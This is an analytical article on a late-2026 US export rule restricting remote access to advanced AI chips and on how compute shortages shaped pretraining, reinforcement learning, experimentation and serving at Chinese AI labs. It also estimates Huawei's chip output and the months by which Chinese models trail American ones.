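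*Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, Chinese firms were hurrying to secure more capacity abroad because they were worried about the Remote Access Security Act. The bill, which covers the remote use of restricted technology, had already passed the House of Representatives. Nvidia was also tightening its terms. It reportedly told cloud providers abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue from customers outside China, which still allowed Chinese customers to provide almost half (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

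### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

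The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on these chips. The document calls them "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but the new term covers the same chips as before.

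Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule controls the supply of chips, so AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) is not quite accurate in describing it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the position of 2009 and 2014 without overturning it entirely. Operators have a practical reason to comply because they need more chips and could lose their supply if they break the rule.

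"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between linked data centres, because the rule adds up their computing power. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. The word "aggregate" suggests that they share a single allowance, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment to BIS on both the threshold and the method of adding up.

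Several provisions deal with ways around the licence. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence when it starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, even if someone else imported them. US rules often exempt foreign-made products with only a small American component, but that exemption doesn't apply here, so a restricted chip is still covered when it's installed in a foreign-made server. Data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

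Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, are exempt if the operator reports them. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's recommendations, but not to train a large language model.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is broader in one respect, because it can apply even to a buyer with no Chinese customers. BIS can add more countries, and it warns of consequences, such as import restrictions, for governments that tolerate evasion. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips manufactured abroad, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

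BIS issued all of this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

### What the press got wrong

The published rule lets Chinese AI firms rent advanced chips in data centres in other countries up to the threshold without a licence, and above it with one. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, an advance report based on two people familiar with the process, had predicted that the rule would prevent such use.

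*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) makes two other mistakes. It says the restricted data centres are in countries under American arms embargoes, but their location doesn't matter, so a data centre in Norway needs a licence if it rents enough chips to a Chinese lab. It also says companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get their licences, which would put the real start of the rule in February 2027.

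The 90 days apply only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". New shipments have needed a licence since 19 November. Chips already on their way that day get a grace period, which ends on 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI.

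Existing operators also can't be entirely sure of the legal status of their past rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements on this significant but open to challenge.

### The first effects

Bankers and suppliers reacted faster than the rule required. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused the $480 million loan for the Malaysian data centre. According to Benjamin Ho of Maybank, at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. The new licence requirement for the region would explain the suspended deliveries even if none of those customers had Chinese tenants.

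Nvidia's resellers told neoclouds that they wouldn't supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. This is stricter than the BIS rule, which would allow those neoclouds to rent out hundreds of chips. A reseller has to judge what its customer will do with the hardware, and refusing everyone with a Chinese tenant is easier than counting TPP. If this policy spreads, the threshold will matter much less in practice, because a lab can only rent what an operator is willing to offer.

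SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. At $7.72 an hour, the rental price of a B300 at the end of October, this would pay for

$12.58 billion ÷ ($7.72 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 186,000 B300s for a year

or 62,000 for three years. That is only a rough guide to scale. Long contracts are cheaper per hour, some of the business may involve other chips, and a delayed deal could still go ahead under a licence.

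The October price predates the rule, and prices may now fall outside China and rise inside it. Operators abroad that lose Chinese tenants will have unused chips to rent out, which should make renting cheaper for everyone else. Inside China, Ho expects fierce competition for scarce computing power. Black-market hardware was already expensive there before BIS acted, with a rack of B300s selling for $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

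Ho thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed because they invested early in data centres at home. Even so, Tencent and Alibaba both told investors the rule would slow them down. Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they would have to rent from their rivals, and the rule could delay Moonshot's K4 by several months.

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by warning of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the same day that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Beijing was in an awkward position to complain because it was still holding back about 600,000 H200s that the United States had been willing to let into China.

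### What a lab can still do abroad

Pretraining a large model is the hardest task to fit under the threshold. The cluster that trained V3 had nearly three times the permitted TPP. If 760 H100s ran at the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, they would take 146 days to pretrain V3 and about 435 days to pretrain V4-Pro. A lab could tolerate a 146-day run, but its competitors would have released newer models by the end of a 435-day one.

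Other kinds of training do fit. MiniMax used 512 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 8 million, for M1's reinforcement learning. Experiments on small models need far less.

The choice of chip also matters because the threshold is based on arithmetic performance, not memory. The table shows how many chips of each type fit under the threshold and what they provide in total.

| Chip | Number under the threshold | Combined memory | Combined memory bandwidth |
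|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 760 | 61 TB | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | about 760 | 107 TB | 3,600 TB/s |
| B300 | about 214 | 58 TB | 1,700 TB/s |

For the same allowance, a lab gets about twice as much memory bandwidth from H200s as from B300s, which helps with serving users and generating attempts in reinforcement learning. H200s should also make better use of the allowance in pretraining, because a B300 reaches its full TPP only with 4-bit numbers. But the lab would have to pay for three and a half times as many chips. A lab could probably rent any number of H20s abroad, because the rule covers chips on BIS's advanced-computing list and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay off it.

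A lab could also rent from several unconnected operators, staying under the threshold at each. This would work for serving, where each group of chips handles requests separately. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips for K3, so one data centre could run eleven such groups of H200s, or three of B300s, under the threshold. Splitting the chips this way wouldn't work for pretraining, because connecting the sites closely enough for that would probably make them linked data centres under the rule.

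SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train models in China and use data centres abroad to serve users, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would reverse the earlier practice of labs such as Moonshot, which used the best chips they rented abroad for training. Training would also compete for the Nvidia chips already in China, because Chinese-made chips are weakest at training.

Open weights offer another way to serve users. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A cloud company in Europe or the United States can download K3 and run it for its own customers on as many Blackwell chips as it likes. It would be providing computing power to those customers, not Moonshot, so the rule doesn't seem to apply. This is less certain if the company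 pays Moonshot a share of the revenue or runs the model on Moonshot's behalf, because the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Alibaba can't use this route for the largest Qwen models because it doesn't publish their weights.

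## Where the shortage was felt: pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving

The four main labs got their chips in different ways and describe their shortages differently. In the table, "reported" marks information from anonymous sources or leaked documents that the company hasn't confirmed.

| Lab | Main sources of chips | What it says it lacked | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
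| DeepSeek | A100s and H800s from before the bans; Huawei's Ascend chips for part of its serving; smuggled Nvidia chips (reported) | Compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning; high-end chips to serve V4-Pro | V4-Pro's high launch price; limits on free users in November 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Its own Nvidia chips, some from 2018; T-Head's chips; data centres abroad | Compute for next-generation research; servers for cloud customers | A growing backlog of orders; a lower growth target from November 2026 |
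| Moonshot (Kimi) | Rented H800s; Blackwell chips rented abroad (reported) | Chips as good and as numerous as those of American labs; capacity to serve K3 | A pause in new subscriptions in July 2026; a dropped $150 million contract (reported) |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Several Chinese makes for serving; Nvidia chips rented abroad (reported) | Capacity for its coding service | Subscription sales cut to about a fifth in January 2026; GLM-5.5 behind schedule (reported) |

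Most of these visible signs concern serving, but serving may not have suffered most, because outsiders can see a company turning customers away more easily than they can see the experiments it couldn't run.

### Pretraining

DeepSeek's two V4 models give the best evidence of how having less pretraining compute affects a model. V4-Flash took about a quarter as much as V4-Pro. Before any post-training, V4-Pro scored 62.6 on a test of factual recall and V4-Flash scored 33.9, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Their scores on competition mathematics were much closer, at 64.5 and 57.4. After post-training, V4-Flash did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it could think for longer, but it still did worse on knowledge.

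A lab can therefore make up for some missing pretraining by having the model write more tokens before it answers. This takes more chip time later, first for the reinforcement learning the model needs to make good use of long reasoning, and then for every answer as long as the company offers the model.

The labs also avoided new pretraining where they could. DeepSeek built V3.2 on an earlier pretraining run, and Zhipu did the same with GLM-5.4. But Moonshot pretrained a much larger model, K3, reportedly on Blackwell chips. The November 2026 rule has since made those chips harder to rent abroad.

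### Why reinforcement learning is mostly writing

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts, so it has to write them first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes 16 attempts at each question. A program scores them and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

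Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing about the task from the chip time. This happens often with hard tasks. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, 16 attempts have only a 15 percent chance of including a success. The tasks that could teach the model most therefore need the most attempts. When DeepSeek created artificial tasks for training V3.2 as an agent, it kept only those the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. For the 4,417 tasks it kept, that comes to about 440,000 attempts.

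In reinforcement learning, memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write attempts, as it does in serving, and writing them usually takes longer than updating the weights. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a team that had Blackwell chips, reports that generating attempts takes up most of the time in RL for a large mixture-of-experts model. The training system for Beam, another recent language model, could use up to 8,576 chips to write attempts and 1,920 to update the weights, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

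DeepSeek used the same chips in turn for each stage of training R1. The chips generated 8,192 attempts, scored them and updated the weights, and the software cleared the model from their memory between stages. A few very long attempts can delay everything else in this setup. In newer asynchronous systems, such as Beam's, one group of chips keeps generating attempts while another updates the weights. Zhipu also developed asynchronous methods for GLM-5 so that the model could learn continuously from long tasks (*GLM-5* (2026)).

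Splitting RL into text generation and training helps a lab that is short of good chips, because the generation can run on hardware that would be poor for pretraining, such as the H20. The H20 ban came less than three months after R1 had shown other labs what RL could do, so it probably hurt Chinese labs more than the chip's low computing power suggests.

AI chips aren't always the bottleneck, however. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, reports that the AI chips often had spare capacity. The delays came from the ordinary processors that managed sessions, split text into tokens and ran the sandboxes. A lab can fix this kind of shortage with money and engineering, since the controls don't cover ordinary processors.

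### From tasks to chip-hours

The cost of writing the attempts follows from four numbers:

chip-hours = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 trained by RL alone, to estimate how much chip time each attempt at a question took. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million attempts in total. It used 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Each attempt therefore took about 68 seconds of one chip's time, including scoring and updating the weights.

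DeepSeek later collected correct mathematics answers from a partly trained R1, and these averaged about 6,100 tokens. If R1-Zero's attempts were similarly long, averaging 6,000 tokens, each chip produced about 88 tokens per second.

Attempts at agent tasks, such as repairing software, can be much longer because the model works through many steps. DeepSeek prepared about 85,000 agent tasks for V3.2. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt:

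85,000 × 16 × 50,000 = 68 billion tokens

68 billion ÷ (88 × 3,600) ≈ 215,000 chip-hours

This is a quarter as many attempts as R1-Zero made, but it takes twice as many chip-hours. Going through the tasks ten times would take about 2.1 million chip-hours, four-fifths of what V3's pretraining took. The 50,000 tokens and the ten passes are assumptions, but not extreme ones for long software tasks.

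Faster chips greatly reduce the number of chip-hours needed. Shan and colleagues measured nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt when B200s served V4-Pro. At 2.17 kilowatts per chip, that is about 1,085 tokens per second, so the same 68 billion tokens would take only 17,400 chip-hours. The comparison exaggerates the B200's advantage because the test involved no scoring or weight updates, used much newer software, and may have counted input tokens as well as output tokens. Even so, a lab without Blackwell chips would need many more chips to do the same amount of RL.

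### What R1's $294,000 covered

In early 2025, RL seemed to need little compute. Post-training had taken 5,000 of V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours, and R1 suggested that a lab with a good pretrained model could add strong reasoning with very little more. DeepSeek seemed to confirm this later that year, when it reported the cost as $294,000 in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper.

That figure covers 147,000 H800-hours at an assumed $2 each: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 itself and 5,000 for producing training examples. It leaves out the official training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, which cost about 19 times as much. It also leaves out trials on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, which gave DeepSeek the confidence to use the method on the full-size model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (October 2025) still presented the low cost as making sophisticated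 models easier for other companies to develop, which is true for companies that start from V3's weights, since those are free to download.

The budgets grew quickly after that. The table compares all four models with V3's pretraining, which took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, although MiniMax built M1 on a model other than V3.

| Model | Compute for RL (GPU-hours) | Compared with V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
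| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 5,000, for all post-training | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 147,000, including training examples | 5.5% |
| MiniMax M1, 2025 | about 258,000 | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | more than 266,000, if DeepSeek's "10%" refers to V3's pretraining | more than 10% |

DeepSeek's researchers found that their models kept improving as they used more compute for reinforcement learning, and they expected further gains from using even more (*DeepSeek-V3.2*). This is stronger evidence that compute held DeepSeek back than a general complaint about chips, because it links a particular use of compute to a measured result. It doesn't show how soon the gains would have levelled off.

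For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, most or all with their own reinforcement learning. It then merged them into a single model, which wrote attempts and learned to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each next token. Like reinforcement learning, this merging used chips to generate attempts.

Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes in K3's reinforcement learning. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites Moonshot's technical report as saying that K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. That is 2.8 times as many as V3, so each attempt of the same length needs more memory reading and arithmetic. Beam's main training jobs ran more than 80 million attempts, 15 times as many as R1-Zero's. By 2026, RL was no longer a small addition that a lab short of chips could easily run.

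### Experiments and failed runs

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which could supply about 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year. The official run used 2.8 million, or about 16 percent. That leaves most of a year's computing for other work, such as experiments. DeepSeek left these out of its published cost, and Yang Zhilin called them a major part of Moonshot's costs.

Small experiments matter because the savings they find multiply. Suppose that one idea in 20 works, that each test uses 1 percent of the compute of a final run, and that each success cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.15, about what Moonshot found when it gave K2 more experts to choose from. A lab with the compute for 100 tests finds five improvements, which together halve the compute it needs. A lab with the compute for 25 tests finds one or two, which cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. The first lab then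 gets 1.7 times as much out of every chip-hour in its final run, and it probably has more chips for that run.

This is why Lin Junyang's remark that Qwen couldn't run every pretraining experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model may be more serious than it sounds.

A failed test on a small model wastes little compute, but a failure at full size can waste a great deal. Losing two weeks on V3's cluster would waste 688,000 GPU-hours, nearly five times what R1's reinforcement learning used. The Financial Times reported that a run of R2 on Ascend chips failed, which would be the clearest example if the account is right. Such failures also do more harm to labs with few clusters, because they have nowhere else to run the next attempt.

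Chinese labs need to run fewer experiments because they can use one another's published results. Moonshot based K2 on the design of DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, the optimiser Moonshot had used for K2 nine months earlier. Moonshot has also published the design of Mooncake, its serving system, and ByteDance has released software for RL. American companies can read the same papers, so this sharing helps Chinese labs keep up with one another more than it closes the gap with the United States.

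### Serving and training on the same chips

A lab can use the same chips to generate attempts for RL and to answer users, so it can easily move them between the two jobs. A busy week for the app can therefore slow down research, which is close to what Lin complained about in January 2026.

DeepSeek's engineers built a chip-sharing system in which the cluster's scheduler can interrupt any task at any time to free chips for more urgent work. When the scheduler interrupts a model mid-attempt, the system saves the running record of the conversation. It also keeps a log of every token written so far, so the attempt can continue later even if a chip has broken down.

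Restarting an interrupted attempt from the beginning would be simpler, but it would distort the training. If interruptions come once an hour on average, a ten-minute attempt has an 85 percent chance of finishing without one, while a two-hour attempt has a 14 percent chance. Short attempts would be overrepresented among those that finish, and the model would learn to write shorter answers.

To keep V3.2's answers cheap and fast to serve, DeepSeek set stricter limits on their length during RL. It also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with looser limits. The table gives each model's score, with its average number of output tokens in brackets.

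| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 2,386 (42,000) | 2,701 (77,000) | 2,708 (22,000) |
| Mathematical olympiad questions | 78.3 (27,000) | 84.5 (45,000) | 83.3 (18,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) | 37.7 (15,000) |

DeepSeek could have offered its users stronger reasoning by spending almost twice as many tokens on each answer. It trained Speciale only on reasoning data, so the looser limits on answer length may not explain the whole difference. Any company would also prefer cheaper answers, whatever its supply of chips. And Gemini matched Speciale in programming with less than a third as many tokens, so DeepSeek's problem was partly its methods. But a shortage of serving chips affects a lab more when its model needs more tokens for the same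 result.

DeepSeek also ran into its rivals' shortages when its engineers tested V4 in spring 2026. They left some scores blank for Moonshot's K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 because those companies' services were too busy to answer. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to respond to many of their queries, so overloaded services may not be unique to China.

### How open weights help with serving

Once a lab publishes its weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Shan and colleagues ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several types of Nvidia hardware the day it was released. By June 2026, they estimated that Nvidia's GB300 system, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips, could serve it for $0.156 per million output tokens. DeepSeek was charging about $0.83 after its price cut. A provider using these chips, which DeepSeek can't lawfully buy, would have to charge more than its bare costs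 but could still undercut DeepSeek.

Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to run on chips from seven Chinese makers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. This gives Chinese cloud companies more ways to serve the model when one maker runs out of stock. Such flexibility would matter much less for a closed model, which runs only where its developer chooses.

Releasing open weights doesn't give a lab more chips for pretraining or RL, and the lab usually earns nothing when another company serves its model. A lab that relies on others to serve its users may therefore have less money for its next training run. DeepSeek has also continued to make its own serving cheaper. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a redesigned small model from September 2026 that is meant to make running agents on long tasks cheaper.

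### Did the shortage lead labs to publish their weights?

Some observers think the shortage explains why Chinese labs are so open. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for other developers, argues that a lack of chips "likely" encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese labs have published, and calls open source a pragmatic way to progress faster by sharing knowledge. The shortage plausibly explains why the labs worked on efficiency, but it is a weaker explanation for why they gave the results away, since a company could have kept its efficient methods secret and used them to undercut its competitors.

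The evidence from Jin and colleagues is also more about developers than labs. Besides the rise in copied projects, they found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards saving compute, for example by compressing models. Neither finding explains why a lab published its weights.

The labs have given other reasons for their releases. DeepSeek wrote that it released small models trained on R1's answers to give more people access to powerful AI at a lower energy cost. Liang said in 2024 that open source was more about culture than business, and that it helped attract talent. Zhipu wrote that it released GLM-5 to advance efficient AI agents, and Lin recalled that Qwen published its 1.8-billion-parameter model to help students. None of them mentioned a shortage of chips for serving in these statements. Companies like to give generous reasons for what they do, so a more practical motive is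 still possible.

The labs' actions are better evidence of whether they published weights mainly to relieve their servers. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service first and ran short of capacity before it published the weights. A lab trying mainly to relieve its servers would have published them on the first day. Alibaba keeps its largest models closed, although they take the most chips to serve.

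DeepSeek fits the theory better, because it published V4-Pro's weights on the day it warned that it couldn't serve the model at full capacity. But it had already published the weights of V3 and R1 before it complained of any shortage of serving chips. The shortage probably meant these labs gave up less by releasing their weights, since they couldn't have served all their potential users anyway, but it doesn't seem to have been their main reason for doing so.

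## How large the compute gap was and how far the models lagged

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had between a twentieth and an eighth of the world's AI computing power, depending on whether the count includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Yet their best models have usually been only four to eight months behind the best American ones.

### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk reached its total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up four sources:

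| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A colleague independently estimated how much compute Chinese labs would need to train and serve their models, and got nearly the same total. ChinaTalk still considers the figure accurate only to within an order of magnitude. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, the total would be about 3 million.

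Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned more than 70 percent, and Google alone had about a quarter. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the Chinese share was a little over a million.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they include. Epoch counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own. ChinaTalk's estimate of lawful purchases plus its estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips comes to 1.16 million, or about 6 percent of the world total. This doesn't independently confirm Epoch's estimate, because ChinaTalk took much of its chip data from Epoch.

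In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. It estimated that 72 percent of the computing power was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China, including Chinese-made chips. By location, the United States had about 7 times as much as China, compared with 14 times as much by ownership. If China's share includes rented and smuggled chips, the rest of the world has about six times as much computing power as China.

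All these figures are in H100-equivalents, which count only a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s by this measure but about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. China therefore had much more capacity for serving models than the totals suggest.

The same unit overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's figures count an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, as 0.77 of an H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100.

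### How much Huawei makes

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-designed chips. The table gives estimates of Huawei's annual output and, where the source provides it, its total computing power as a share of Nvidia's.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips (under 3%) | 1 million chips | 2 million chips (1%) |
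| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 chips (5%) | 2 million chips (4%) | 4 million chips (2%) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips (under 4%) | |

McGuire treated Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025 as an extreme assumption, four times the US government's estimate. Epoch AI (2026) later estimated that Huawei had made about that many. Huawei seems to have made far more chips than American officials expected, but it is still far behind Nvidia because Nvidia's output has grown too.

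Much of the disagreement over China's AI chip output in 2025 was about the supply of memory. The Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so 1.5 million dies would be enough for 750,000 chips, close to Epoch's estimate. Epoch assumes that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled enough foreign memory to finish them.

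McGuire reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 figures are weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make than they seem.

Epoch's estimate for 2026 consists of 430,000 910Cs, built with the last of that foreign memory, and 1.07 million of the newer Ascend 950s. The 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, half the H100's. In H100-equivalents, that gives

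(430,000 × 0.77) + (1,070,000 × 0.5) ≈ 870,000

which nearly matches Epoch's 880,000. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful.

About half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950PRs, the cheaper version, with memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the H100's. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

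### Why Huawei can't simply make more

US and allied controls stop Huawei's chip manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

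With fewer transistors per square millimetre, a chip needs more silicon to reach the same speed, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve yield, the share of dies that work. At an example rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, has a 26 percent chance of working, compared with 45 percent for a die of 400 square millimetres, the size in the 950. The smaller dies make the 950 less powerful on paper than the chip it replaces. McGuire noticed this drop in Huawei's published plans and took it as a sign that SMIC was struggling, or that TSMC had made most of the earlier chips.

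High-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024, is the more immediate limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce it in quantity in 2026. Epoch estimates that Chinese-made memory would be enough for about 240,000 units of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and that smuggled memory would be enough for another 80,000.

Epoch expects Chinese memory makers to catch up somewhat, with Nvidia's advantage in usable memory falling from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives

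11 × 9 ≈ 99

so Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it had only Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach about 11 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These forecasts depend on Huawei's published plans and guesses about smuggling, and earlier forecasts underestimated Huawei's output. But Epoch's upper estimate of that output for 2026 is 6 percent of Nvidia's. Even doubling Huawei's production would barely change the overall compute ratio between the US and China.

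### How to turn test scores into months

A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between the date when American models reached its level and its own release. Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so the lag has to be estimated, and two methods are common. One takes the American models that scored just below and just above the Chinese one and uses their release dates as limits. The other draws a trend line through each country's best models and measures how many months apart the two lines reach the same score.

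scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post on Moonshot's Kimi K3, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model, which requires a forecast.

Combining many tests into one score also takes some care. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

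p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model gets more credit for solving tasks that few others can solve, and researchers can compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

CAISI puts the models' abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

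Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap corresponds to about six months of progress.

### What the tests found

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The table gives more recent cases. The lags for the first three come from comparing release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data.

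| Chinese model | Index or tester | Comparable American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | Epoch AI | o1-mini to o1 | 5.3 to 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | Epoch AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 | 7.5 to 8 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Epoch AI | GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | 5 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
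| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, using Epoch's method | GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Apart from the last row, the lag seems to have shrunk a little in 2026, but each estimate is uncertain by a few months. These rows don't show the steady widening that DeepSeek's researchers described in December 2025.

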